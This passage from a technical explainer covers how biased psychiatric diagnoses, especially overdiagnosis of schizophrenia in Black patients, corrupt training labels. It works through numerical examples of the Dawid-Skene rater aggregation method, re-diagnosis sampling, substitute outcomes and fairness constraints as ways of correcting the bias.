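- **Error rates have an upper limit.** If a developer assumed that clinicians never mislabel more than half of any kind of patient, the 95% figure would imply that at least 90% of the men with paranoid mania have schizophrenia.
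- **The features form natural clusters.** *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* uses the way features are distributed within each true category. This could separate the men with paranoid mania from the other patients, but the developer would still need a name for the cluster, and its most common recorded label is schizophrenia.
- **Labels come with confidence scores.** These help if clinicians are less sure when they are wrong. A clinician who always reads paranoid mania as schizophrenia may be quite sure.

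*Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) divides the features into those that determine the true condition and those that contribute to the errors. It proves that a developer who can recover the second set can identify a version of the error matrix. A developer who puts race only in the second set has to assume that Black and white patients with the same recorded symptoms are equally likely to have schizophrenia, which is part of what researchers dispute. The timing of mood symptoms fits neither set, because it helps determine the correct diagnosis and the Cincinnati interviewers also seem to have made errors in assessing it.

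Sulaiman and Roy correct labels using an explicit incentive to bring the groups' rates closer together, which builds in a similar assumption about who is ill. They also describe a method by Tjandra and Wiens that relies on new information from a clinical expert, who checks the labels of a small subset of patients. The model learns from these checks which kinds of case tend to be mislabeled, and training then gives suspect labels less weight. Several diagnoses of each patient can also supply the missing information. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) builds on a proof that three labels are enough to identify a class-dependent error matrix if their errors are independent given the true condition.

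## Combining several diagnosticians and re-diagnosing a sample

When several clinicians have diagnosed the same patients, their disagreements contain information about their mistakes. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each clinician's error rates and the patients' true conditions together from patient records, even when no correct diagnoses are known.

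### One round of the Dawid-Skene method

Suppose three clinicians each diagnose the same 1,000 patients with psychosis, of whom 500 have schizophrenia. Clinicians 1 and 2 are fairly accurate, with *a* and *b* both 0.10. Clinician 3 overdiagnoses schizophrenia, with *a* = 0.50 and *b* = 0.10. The developer sees only the diagnoses.

1. The program starts from the majority vote. At least two clinicians recorded schizophrenia in 536 patients, so it provisionally counts those patients as having it and the other 464 as not.
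2. It counts each clinician's errors against that vote. Clinician 3 recorded schizophrenia in 207 of the 464, so *a* is about 0.45. For clinicians 1 and 2, the figure is 27 of 464, or 0.06.
3. It uses these rates to calculate each patient's chance of having schizophrenia. Take a patient in whom clinicians 1 and 3 recorded it and clinician 2 did not. The chance that a patient has schizophrenia and gets these three diagnoses is 0.536 × 0.882 × 0.118 × 0.920 = 0.0513. The chance that a patient doesn't have it and gets the same diagnoses is 0.464 × 0.058 × 0.942 × 0.446 = 0.0113. The patient's probability of schizophrenia is therefore 0.0513/(0.0513 + 0.0113), or 82%.
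4. It counts the errors again, with this patient as 0.82 of a case of schizophrenia and 0.18 of a case of something else. Clinician 3's *a* rises to 0.48.

The program repeats the last two steps until the numbers stop changing. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the general formulas for these steps, which are usually called the E-step (for the patients' probabilities) and the M-step (for the error rates).

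| Who recorded schizophrenia | Patients | Probability after one round | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three clinicians | 367 | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Clinicians 1 and 2 | 43 | 97% | 94% |
| Clinician 3 and one other | 126 | 82% | 64% |
| Only clinician 1 or only clinician 2 | 54 | 24% | 17% |
| Only clinician 3 | 207 | 4% | 2% |
| Nobody | 203 | 0.3% | 0.2% |

A majority vote would treat the second and third rows alike. The Dawid-Skene method gives them very different probabilities because it estimates that clinician 3's diagnoses of schizophrenia are weaker evidence of the illness. In simulations in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), the method's labels were correct 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points more often than majority vote's when no labeler was worse than chance. The advantage was 8.7 to 10.8 points when labelers made errors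 at different rates in the two categories, as clinician 3 does.

The method works only if the clinicians err independently given the true condition. Among patients without schizophrenia, clinician 2 must be no more likely to diagnose it when clinician 1 has. Any agreement beyond chance can then come only from the patients' true conditions, so the method can use agreement as a sign of accuracy.

Three clinicians are just enough to estimate the seven unknowns, which are the true rate and each clinician's *a* and *b*. Their diagnoses can combine in eight ways, which gives seven independent counts once the total is fixed. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives formulas for the unknowns in this case and states that they have no basis when the errors are not independent. The estimates use all seven counts, so none is left to test whether the errors are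 independent.

### When all three clinicians share a bias

In the hypothetical hospital used earlier, 200 of 1,000 Black men have schizophrenia, 300 have mania with paranoid delusions and 500 have other affective psychoses. Suppose three clinicians each diagnose every man. Each clinician records schizophrenia in 90% of the men who have it, 95% of those with paranoid mania and 5% of the rest. Apart from their shared tendency to record paranoid mania as schizophrenia, their errors are random.

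The Dawid-Skene method estimates that 50% of the men have schizophrenia, but the true figure is 20%. It also estimates that *a* is 0.05 for each clinician, when the true value is 0.39. The table shows what happens as more clinicians agree.

| Clinicians who have seen the man, all recording schizophrenia | Probability of schizophrenia according to the method | Share who actually have it |
|---|---|---|
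| One | 95% | 37% |
| Two | 99.7% | 37% |
| Three | 99.98% | 36% |

The second and third opinions add almost nothing, because clinicians who share a bias make the same mistakes. If they had made the same number of errors independently, three matching diagnoses would have been right 76% of the time. The developer would also get no warning, because the wrong estimates exactly reproduce the number of men with each combination of diagnoses.

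Torrance (1994) found the same pattern in such models. When some observers' errors were dependent, the models underestimated those observers' error rates and overestimated the error rates of any independent observers. They also usually overestimated how common a disease was if fewer than half of patients had it. If a fourth clinician joined the invented hospital and diagnosed every man correctly, the method would estimate that this clinician missed about 60% of schizophrenia cases.

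Clinicians in a hospital are unlikely to err independently, because they read each other's notes. Even the structured interviewers in the Cincinnati study knew the working diagnosis. If a developer's model weighted that study's three diagnoses equally, the clinicians and interviewers could outvote the blinded experts.

### Models that allow for dependence and difficulty

One remedy is to estimate the dependence between raters along with the model's other parameters. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) adds a number for each pair of raters that measures how much more often they agree than the true label explains. In the fullest version, this number can differ between true categories, so the model allows raters to agree more often on one kind of case than on another.

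They tested it on six language models acting as judges. It labelled 90% of items correctly in a test of whether a passage answered a question, compared with 82% for a weighted vote that assumed independence. The figures were 79% and 72% for toxic comments, and 68% and 61% for judging the accuracy of summaries. They also proved that a method assuming independence can keep making errors no matter how many raters it has, even when each rater is better than chance.

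The added unknowns require more raters. With six raters, the fullest version of the model has 43 unknowns and 63 independent counts to estimate them from, but with three it would have 13 unknowns and only seven counts. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* adds that when there are few diagnostic tests, several assumptions about dependence may fit the data equally well and still give different error rates. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest checking the results against a small set of cases with known labels, which a hospital would first have to obtain.

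Other models, such as GLAD, allow for difficult cases. In GLAD, the chance that a rater is right is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*αβ*)), where *α* is the rater's ability and *β* is how easy the case is. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when *β* is 1 but only 55% of the time when *β* is 0.1. As long as *β* is positive, a hard case in this model pushes capable raters towards guessing, whereas paranoid mania in the invented hospital pushes them all towards the same wrong answer.

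*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats labeling as a form of measurement. To find where errors come from, it divides disagreement into the difficulty of the case, the rater's lasting habits, passing lapses such as tiredness, and a tendency for particular pairs of raters to judge alike. The data came from four people who read 500 pairs of sentences and judged whether one sentence followed from the other, then reviewed their own and each other's answers two months later.

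All four sources contributed. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error, but some of that association arises because the researchers identified ambiguity partly from the raters' own answers. Some raters were consistently stricter than others when reviewing answers, and certain pairs accepted each other's reasoning more than expected from their general habits.

A hospital could use such an analysis to decide whether to write clearer criteria or retrain particular clinicians, but not to learn the patients' true conditions. Chew and colleagues counted an answer as an error if it differed from the consensus or if the rater later rejected it, so a mistake that everyone made and stood by would count as correct. They acknowledge that two raters may agree because they share a rule of thumb or learned from the same guidelines.

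### What aggregation does to the gap between groups

Adding clinicians can also widen a racial gap in diagnoses before narrowing it. In *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) proved that the difference between two groups' rates of positive labels, after the labels are combined, approaches the true difference as raters are added, provided that enough raters are competent and their errors are independent. But in small crowds whose members are biased in the same direction, majority voting can increase the bias.

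The Cincinnati rates illustrate both results. Among patients without schizophrenia, a single clinician recorded a broad schizophrenia diagnosis in 47% of African American men and 15% of other patients, a gap of 32 percentage points. If independent clinicians with these error rates decided by majority vote, the gap would grow to 39 points with three clinicians and 42 with nine. It would then shrink slowly, to 27 points with 101 clinicians and about 3 with 1,001. Voting quickly removes errors in the group with the 15% error rate, but a rate of 47% is so close to 50% that removing most of the errors takes a very large panel.

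Singer and colleagues also offer a correction called FairCrowd, which adjusts each group's cut-off until the difference in positive labels between groups falls below a chosen limit. It can work with any method of combining labels and doesn't need the true labels. On a set of 1,000 criminal defendants labeled by members of the public, it reduced the racial gap in predicted reoffending without lowering the F1 score of majority voting. But the developer has to choose the limit, and a developer who sets it near zero assumes that schizophrenia is equally common in both groups, or that it should be diagnosed equally often even if it isn't.

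### Inferring agreement when each patient has one diagnosis

Most hospital records contain one clinician's judgment of each case. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) propose a way to estimate whether other experts would have agreed. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions and select the cases where it predicts a decision with a probability above some threshold, such as 95%. They then drop the cases where the prediction depends mostly on the past decisions of one or a few experts.

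The final model learns from the experts' decisions in the remaining cases and from a recorded outcome in all others. The researchers developed the method for child-abuse hotlines, where staff decide which calls to investigate and the recorded outcome is whether a child was later removed from home. Some children are at risk but don't need to be removed, so the staff's decisions can add information that the outcome lacks.

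To test the effect of bias, the researchers simulated 20 experts choosing emergency patients for priority care. The table compares the models' AUC for identifying the patients who truly needed priority.

| Simulated bias | Trained on outcomes | Trained on expert decisions | Combined method | Shift in selection against women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the experts reject every woman | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 10 points |
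| Every expert rejects 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 | 19 points |
| One expert sees 95% of the women and rejects them all | 0.795 | 0.615 | 0.801 | 21 points |
| Every expert rejects every woman | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 | 59 points |

When half of the experts reject every woman, or all of them reject 80% of the women who need priority, their decisions are too unpredictable for the method to select. When one expert sees nearly all the women and rejects them, the decisions are predictable, but the method can drop those cases because the predictions depend on a single expert. In Cincinnati, an *a* of 0.47 would be far below the 95% threshold. The 95% error rate for paranoid mania in the invented hospital would be right at that threshold, and if it were slightly higher, the method would treat the clinicians' most consistent mistake as a trusted label.

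De-Arteaga and colleagues state that the method assumes consistent experts are correct, and that the records alone can't test this assumption. They suggest looking for a large shift in how often the model selects each group. A 59-point shift would be hard to miss, but the first three rows also show sizable shifts, even though the method improved accuracy there. In psychiatry, a real difference in illness could also produce a shift.

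Agreement among experts is the weakest evidence of accuracy when they have the same training, see the same notes or know each other's conclusions. Before their study, Strakowski and colleagues had their structured interviewers assess other patients jointly, and the interviewers' agreement was excellent, with a kappa above 0.90. Yet their diagnoses in the study showed nearly the same racial gap as the clinicians' diagnoses, which a developer could not have detected from the kappa alone.

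### Re-diagnosing a random sample

The developer can instead measure the errors directly. They draw a random sample of patients from each group, have them re-diagnosed by a better procedure, and compare the results with the recorded labels to estimate *a* and *b*. They can use these rates in the corrections described earlier for the patients who were not re-diagnosed.

The number of patients needed depends on the error rate and on how precisely the developer wants to know it. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points, the usual approximation is

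*n* = 1.96² × *a*(1 − *a*) / 0.05².

With *a* = 0.47, this gives 383 patients. For *b*, the developer puts *b* in place of *a* and counts patients who have the condition.

| Error rate | Patients needed for ±5 points | Patients needed for ±10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 383 | 96 |
| 0.15 | 196 | 49 |
| 0.10 | 139 | 35 |

The 383 must all be patients without schizophrenia, who can't be identified until they have been re-diagnosed. If 40% of the group has schizophrenia, the developer needs to re-diagnose about 640 patients. The roughly 256 with schizophrenia would be enough to estimate a *b* of 0.10 to within about 4 percentage points.

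That is a large study for one group. The Cincinnati team aimed to recruit about one patient a week, and at that pace recruiting 640 would take more than 12 years. The later blinded study at six medical centers included 241 African American patients. The main obstacle is the work each patient requires, which includes a long interview, a careful review of old records and the time of at least two experts. There are enough patients to recruit, since the Cincinnati hospital alone admitted more than 1,500 people with psychotic symptoms a year.

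Even a margin of 5 points either way leaves considerable uncertainty about the true rate of schizophrenia if the developer applies the error rates at another hospital. If 60% of Black men there have a recorded diagnosis of schizophrenia and *b* is 0.10, the true rate is 38% when *a* is 0.42 and 21% when *a* is 0.52. At the hospital where the sample was drawn, the developer can estimate the true rate directly from the re-diagnoses. If 30% of a random sample of 640 have schizophrenia on re-diagnosis, the rate in the whole group is between about 26% and 34%.

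### Why patients without the label belong in the sample

Re-diagnosing only the patients recorded as having schizophrenia would be cheaper, since those are the diagnoses in doubt. But that sample would include no missed cases, so it couldn't be used to estimate *b*, and it couldn't be used to estimate *a* either.

In the first worked example of an error matrix, clinicians were wrong in 12 of their 48 diagnoses of schizophrenia and correctly recorded something else for another 48 patients, so *a* was 12/60, or 0.20. If they had correctly recorded something else for 228 patients, *a* would have been 12/240, or 0.05. A developer who re-diagnosed only the patients labeled with schizophrenia would have found 12 errors in 48 diagnoses in both cases.

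The developer can still sample the two labels at different rates, as long as they then weight the patients to match the hospital's actual mix. Strakowski and colleagues avoided the problem by recruiting patients for their psychotic symptoms, whatever the hospital's diagnosis. Their sample was not fully random, though, because when a patient refused or could not consent, they approached the previous person admitted. This would leave out some of the most severely ill patients.

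### Correcting the remaining labels

A single *a* for each group corrects the total but can still leave the wrong patients labeled, as it did for the men with paranoid mania. The developer therefore has to look for kinds of patient whose labels are wrong especially often. Very high error rates take fewer patients to measure. If clinicians mislabel 95% of men with paranoid mania, about 73 such men are enough to estimate that rate to within 5 points. But developers might not think to check that kind of patient, so a random sample helps because it includes errors that nobody suspected.

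When several clinicians have seen each patient, a developer can use the new diagnoses in the Dawid-Skene method. *VGGSounder* (2025), a project that labels sounds in videos, holds the answers fixed for a trusted set of items and uses each rater's mistakes on that set as starting values for the rater's error matrix. In a hospital, this could help the method detect errors that the clinicians share. But the method would still assume that clinicians err independently on all other patients, and thousands of patients with only ordinary diagnoses could pull the estimates back towards the clinicians' shared view.

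### Whether the better diagnosis should be blinded

All of these corrections depend on a new diagnosis that doesn't share the bias of the original labels. Blinding the experts to race is the most direct protection, and the Cincinnati results support it.

Yet Strakowski and colleagues warn that it is "not possible to make accurate diagnoses in the absence of cultural information". Taken literally, this would undermine their own reference diagnoses. They defend blinding as a way to study clinicians, not to diagnose patients. A developer who trains a model on blinded diagnoses is using them for something closer to diagnosing patients.

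Missing context could bias the estimate of *a* in either direction. Suppose a patient believes that dead relatives send warnings, a belief common in the patient's church. An expert who doesn't know about the church may call the belief a delusion and agree with a mistaken diagnosis of schizophrenia, which would make the estimate too low. The Cincinnati investigators also reworded the transcripts, which might have removed some of the disorganized speech that is a symptom of schizophrenia. If African American patients' speech needed more rewriting, the experts could have missed more real cases among them, which would make the estimate too high.

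The blinded experts were not always sure, either. The interviewers gave eight African American men a broad schizophrenia diagnosis and judged that all eight had been psychotic without significant mood symptoms. For three of these men, one of the two blinded experts at first agreed with the interviewers, but the two experts then settled on the opposite judgment. If those three men really had schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder, the interviewers' *a* for African American men would fall from 8/17, or 47%, to 5/14, or 36%.

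Cultural knowledge can also reduce schizophrenia diagnoses, as the Dutch interview adapted for Moroccan patients did. The objection to blinding is therefore a reason to diagnose some patients in the sample twice, rather than to trust the original labels. Blinded experts should make one diagnosis, and clinicians who know the patient's culture should make the other using an adapted interview. Neither team should see the hospital's diagnosis or the other team's.

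If both teams reject a recorded diagnosis, it is probably wrong. If they disagree, the developer can calculate the correction twice, using the error rates estimated from each team's diagnoses. At a hospital with a recorded rate of 60% and a *b* of 0.10, the true rate would be 30% if *a* is 0.47, as estimated from the blinded experts' diagnoses, and 45% if *a* is 0.35, as estimated from the other team's. Reassessing those patients several years later could show which team was closer.

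## Training on a different outcome

Re-diagnosing several hundred patients from each group can take years of experts' time. A faster option is to train the model on an outcome that depends less on a clinician's opinion, such as the patient's own report of symptoms or what happens to the patient later. Hospital records often contain such outcomes already. But the new outcome has to be close to what the developer wants to know, and the clinicians' original errors may have affected it too.

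### Health costs and chronic illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied the model described earlier that used predicted costs to choose patients for a care-management program. They compared its scores with the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if they scored in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

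The model did not use race, and Black and white patients with the same score later had similar costs. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Unequal access to care and lower trust in doctors may contribute to this difference.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models, changing only the outcome. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

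| Outcome the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The original model's manufacturer also tried an outcome that combined health and costs. With the old outcome, Black patients in its national data had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The new outcome reduced this difference by 84%, to 7,758.

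This worked because the hospital had a better measure of illness than cost. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also confirmed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Psychiatrists have no such test for schizophrenia. The label that improved the model, a count of chronic conditions, came from diagnosis codes, which have errors of their own. One of the conditions counted was psychosis, the kind of diagnosis in dispute here, which was recorded in 5% of Black patients and 3% of white patients.

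### Patients' reports of knee pain

Researchers studying knee arthritis replaced the experts' judgment with patients' own reports. Black patients report more knee pain than other patients, even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally severe. Something outside the knee, such as stress, may make the pain worse, or the grades may leave out damage visible in the X-rays.

The researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 X-ray records from 2,877 patients to predict each patient's pain score. They tested it on 1,295 other patients and measured how much of the racial gap in pain remained after adjusting for either the radiologists' grade or the network's prediction.

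| Adjustment | Racial gap in pain, on a 100-point scale | Share of the gap explained (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% (3–16%) |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% (33–56%) |

Radiologists' grading standards come from decades-old research on white British patients, so they may well miss some causes of pain in other groups. The network's advantage over the radiologists' grades also depended on varied training data, and it fell by about half when the researchers removed all Black patients from the training set.

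The network may have used clues unrelated to knee damage. Dartmouth Health reports that its researchers trained models on X-rays from the same collection to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, with surprising accuracy. Other researchers could identify which clinic had taken an X-ray with more than 95% accuracy, and patients' outcomes differed between clinics. The knee-pain researchers had checked for some of these problems. Their network predicted pain better than the radiologists' grades even within racial and income groups, and they found no sign that it depended on one clinic. However, they could not say which features of the knee it used.

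Psychiatry differs from this example in two ways. A psychiatric note depends on what the clinician chose to ask and write down, whereas an X-ray image is the same whatever the radiologist thinks. Patients are also the best judges of whether their knees hurt, but people with delusions often don't recognize them as delusions.

### Three labels for depression

In *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?*, Tonge and Adams (2026) compared patients' and clinicians' labels for depression. They used the 2012 to 2019 records of 644,387 adults in a network of US community health providers. All had completed the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about depression over the past two weeks with a maximum score of 27. Tonge and Adams trained decision trees, which sort patients through a series of yes-or-no questions, on three labels: a clinician's diagnosis code for depression, a PHQ-9 score of 26 or 27, or both together. The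 table gives results for patients the models had not seen.

| Label | Patients who have it | AUC | Share of them the model flagged | Flagged patients who have the label | Five most important features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's code | 19% | 0.63 | 33% | 37% | Anxiety diagnosis, white race, being unmarried, smoking, female gender |
| Patient's score | 1.3% | 0.62 | 28% | 3% | Younger age, anxiety diagnosis, being unmarried, two blood pressure readings |
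| Both | About 0.6% | 0.63 | 30% | 1% | Younger age, anxiety diagnosis, being unmarried, no hypertension, being heterosexual |

The AUC barely changed. The large differences in the fifth column arise mainly because the second and third labels are rare. For each label, flagged patients were roughly twice as likely as the average patient to have it. These figures can't be used to tell which label is closest to the truth, because the researchers tested each model against the label it was trained on.

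White race was the second most important feature for predicting a clinician's code, but it was not among the top five for the other labels. Clinicians recorded depression in only 44.5% of the patients with the highest questionnaire scores, and they may recognize it more readily in white patients. That would fit the missing mood symptoms in the Cincinnati emergency records.

But the labels also differed in severity. To score 26, a patient must report thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half of the days, while a clinician can record a much milder depression. This difference may explain some of the changes in important features. Tonge and Adams also trained models with a cut-off of 20, which found more of the patient-reported cases (49%), but they list important features only for the higher cut-off. Comparing labels of equal severity would show more clearly what difference the patient's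 own judgment makes.

### Substitute outcomes for psychosis

A developer working on psychosis could consider training a model on symptom scores, the course of the illness, response to treatment or hospital readmission instead of the diagnosis. Clinicians' judgments can affect all four of these outcomes.

Symptom scores usually come from a clinician who interviews the patient and rates each symptom. If the clinician expects schizophrenia, that expectation can affect the ratings, as may have happened with first-rank symptoms in the Cincinnati interviews. A questionnaire that the patient fills in doesn't depend on a clinician's ratings, but a suspicious patient may not answer openly. A score also measures how ill someone is now, and schizophrenia and psychotic mania can produce the same score. Symptom scores would therefore suit a model used to decide who needs help this week better than one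 used to tell the two disorders apart.

The course of illness over several years can reveal early mistakes in diagnosis, but the original diagnosis influences treatment, which affects that course. Suppose clinicians wrongly diagnose schizophrenia in 47% of patients with bipolar disorder in one group and 15% in another, as in the earlier examples. The misdiagnosed patients don't receive a mood stabilizer, and 60% of them are still ill five years later, compared with 30% of those diagnosed correctly. The share still ill will be about 44% in the first group (0.47 × 60% + 0.53 × 30%) and 35% in the second.

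The gap of nearly 10 points is much smaller than the 32-point gap in diagnoses, but misdiagnosis caused all of it. The real effect might be even smaller, since antipsychotics also treat mania. Poverty could also widen the gap if the developer measures recovery by whether patients have jobs and stable housing.

Response to treatment has a similar problem. Antipsychotics can relieve psychosis in both schizophrenia and mania, so improvement on them does little to show which one a patient has. A good response to lithium, a mood stabilizer, would be better evidence of bipolar disorder. But clinicians mostly give lithium to patients they already believe have a mood disorder, so a patient misdiagnosed with schizophrenia may never receive it. If the developer recorded "no response to lithium" for everyone who never took it, the training data would repeat the misdiagnosis.

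Readmission is easy to count, but it depends on someone's decision to admit the patient. A doctor in an emergency department may admit a patient with a recorded diagnosis of schizophrenia more readily than another patient with the same symptoms. Admission also depends on insurance, available beds, whether the police become involved and whether the patient has someone to stay with. Obermeyer and colleagues note that using readmission or death rates to judge hospitals penalizes those that serve poor or non-white patients. People with bipolar disorder also return to hospital, so readmission would be a poor outcome for training a model to diagnose schizophrenia, though a reasonable one for a model used to plan beds.

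Of the four outcomes, the course of illness is closest to the distinction psychiatrists want to make. To use it safely, a developer would need new assessors who don't know the original diagnosis, and would have to account for differences in treatment. That amounts to re-diagnosing patients several years later, at much of the same cost.

### When untested patients count as healthy

Even an accurate laboratory test can produce biased labels if staff test some groups less often, because developers often label untested patients as negative. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examines how this bias affects a model.

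Suppose a test for an infection is perfect, and staff test 90% of infected patients in one group and 60% in another. If untested patients count as healthy, *a* is 0 in both groups, but *b* is 0.10 in the first and 0.40 in the second. By the earlier formula, a model that can identify the group gives a patient with a 70% chance of infection a score of 63% in the first group and 42% in the second. With a 50% cut-off, it flags only the patient in the first group.

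Chang and colleagues compared how often Black and white patients received nine common tests in MIMIC-IV, a widely used collection of records from a Boston hospital. They examined 337,630 admissions of white patients and 80,293 of Black patients. Black patients received seven of the tests, including blood cultures and chest X-rays, significantly less often. The comparison did not adjust for how ill the patients were, so it does not prove that Black patients missed tests they needed.

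Unequal testing does not always make a model less accurate for one group than another. If two groups have the same features and the same risk, a model that cannot tell them apart will perform equally well in both. In simulations, Chang and colleagues found that the gap in performance grew when staff undertested the group with more illness. When staff undertested the group with less illness, the difference in AUC stayed at or below 0.01, even when nearly all of that group's cases went unrecorded. But AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so scores can be far too low in one group even when the AUCs are equal.

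In psychosis, the equivalent of an untested patient is one who drops out of the records. A developer who counts everyone without a later admission as recovered will include people who moved away, lost their insurance, went to prison or died. If Black patients drop out more often, this error would make them look healthier, while overdiagnosis makes them look more ill. The two errors could cancel out in the totals and make the racial gap look believable, even though some patients were wrongly labeled ill and others wrongly labeled recovered.

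### Choosing inputs for an imperfect outcome

If the best available outcome is still biased, the developer can reduce the damage by leaving out some inputs. More information normally helps a model predict the label it was trained on, but Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that it can worsen predictions of the true outcome. They prove that a developer should leave out an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it raises the chance of the recorded label but lowers the chance of the true outcome, or the reverse.

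The main example is arrest records. If two people have the same number of arrests, the one from the more heavily policed neighborhood has probably committed fewer crimes but is more likely to be arrested again. A model that predicts arrests gives that person the higher score.

Past diagnoses can have the same effect. In the earlier example, 10% of patients in each group have schizophrenia, *a* is 0.47 in the high-error group and 0.15 in the other, and *b* is 0.10 in both. The next table applies these figures only to patients who already have one recorded diagnosis of schizophrenia, on the assumption that a second clinician judges them independently.

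| Group | Patients who really have schizophrenia | Patients in whom the second clinician records it |
|---|---|---|
| High-error | 18% | 55% |
| Low-error | 40% | 45% |

A model that predicts a patient's next diagnosis from their group and past diagnosis will rank the high-error group higher, even though fewer patients in that group are ill.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on a synthetic version of the care-management data. They trained two models to predict costs, one on all 150 available inputs and the other on only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details. The model with fewer inputs found more patients who had at least three chronic conditions the following year, whatever the size of the program, and selected more Black patients.

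The algebra in their proof implies that leaving race out reduces the average squared error when less than half of the recorded racial gap is real. This assumes that this gap, measured between otherwise similar patients, is the same throughout the data. Suppose the records show schizophrenia in 20% of white patients and 40% of Black patients, the groups are equal in size, and the white figure is correct. A model with no other inputs predicts 20% and 40% if it uses race, and 30% for everyone if it doesn't.

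If the true rate among Black patients is 25%, the model without race has the smaller average squared error (62.5 against 112.5, in squared percentage points). If the true rate is 35%, the model with race does better (12.5 against 62.5). The choice therefore depends on how much of the gap is diagnostic error. In both cases, leaving race out makes the model overestimate the risk for white patients by 10 points.

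### How to judge a substitute outcome

A developer can check a proposed outcome in the following order, starting with the steps that need no new data.

1. Write down the decision the model will support and what the developer would ideally measure. Readmission may be the right outcome for planning beds and the wrong one for choosing a drug.
2. Find out how each value gets into the record: who decides whether to measure the outcome, who measures it, and whether they know the patient's race and earlier diagnosis. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, asks dataset creators to document how they generated labels and to highlight those that rely on individual discretion or a proxy.
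3. Count the patients in each group who have no recorded outcome. Treat them as unknown, and try to trace or test a random sample of them.
4. Check whether the original diagnosis could have changed the outcome through treatment. One way is to compare patients who had similar symptoms at the start but received different diagnoses. If their later outcomes differ, the cause may be either the treatment or a real difference in illness that the symptom records missed.
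5. Train a model on each candidate outcome and compare whom it selects. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* offers a measure called AEquity for such comparisons. In the care-management data, it showed a clear difference between high-risk Black and white patients when the outcome was cost, and no significant difference when it was chronic conditions. A developer shouldn't simply choose the outcome with the smallest racial difference, because that assumes the groups are equally ill.
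6. Re-diagnose a random sample from each group, including patients who did not have the outcome, using assessors who don't know the outcome or the original diagnosis. Then check whether patients with the same outcome are equally likely to have the illness in both groups. If they aren't, the new outcome has a label bias of its own, and the developer should use the sample to correct it or choose another outcome.

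## Fairness constraints and model tests that rely on biased labels

If no better outcome is available, a developer can keep the recorded diagnoses as labels and add a fairness constraint, which requires the model to treat the groups alike in some respect. The training program then searches the models that meet the constraint for the one that best matches the labels.

Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to flag the same share of patients with the condition in each group (equal true-positive rates). Equalized odds also requires it to flag the same share of patients without the condition in each group (equal false-positive rates). A developer can check demographic parity without diagnostic labels, but checking the other two requires knowing who has the condition, and for that developers usually rely on the recorded diagnoses.

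### When a constraint can undo label bias

Blum and Stangl's *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) showed that a fairness constraint can make a model more accurate when its training labels are biased. In their setting, one group's labels are correct, but a biased labeler has randomly changed some of the other group's positive labels to negative. With enough changed labels, ordinary training produces a model that flags nobody in the second group. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tested this kind of error and found that it widened the gap in true-positive rates much more than leaving members of the group out of the training data did.

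Blum and Stangl proved that requiring equal true-positive rates across groups can recover the best possible classifier when a labeler has changed some of one group's positive labels to negative at random. The positive labels that remain are a representative sample of that group's true cases, so the best classifier has the same recorded true-positive rate in both groups and meets the constraint. A model that flagged nobody in the mislabeled group would also have to flag nobody in the other group, where it would make many errors. If the mislabeled group makes up at most a third of the data and the best classifier is wrong less than a quarter of the time, the constraint works even when the labeler has changed nearly all of that group's positive labels.

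The proof assumes that the best classifier flags the same share of both groups and is wrong equally often in each, so the condition must be equally common in both. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other constraints and kinds of data, but the best classifier must still meet the constraint on the true data.

Equalized odds does not work in this setting because the mislabeled group's recorded negatives include true cases, and when the best classifier flags them, they are counted as false positives. Blum and Stangl say that demographic parity fails too, but their example removes positive cases from the data. If labels are wrong but no patients are missing, their assumptions imply that the best classifier flags the same share of each group and so meets demographic parity.

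With schizophrenia, most errors in Black patients' labels go in the opposite direction, with patients who don't have the disorder recorded as having it. The corresponding constraint is equal false-positive rates. In the earlier example, 10% of each group has schizophrenia, *a* is 0.47 in one group and 0.15 in the other, and *b* is 0.10 in both. The table shows how a model that diagnosed everyone in this example correctly would score against the recorded labels.

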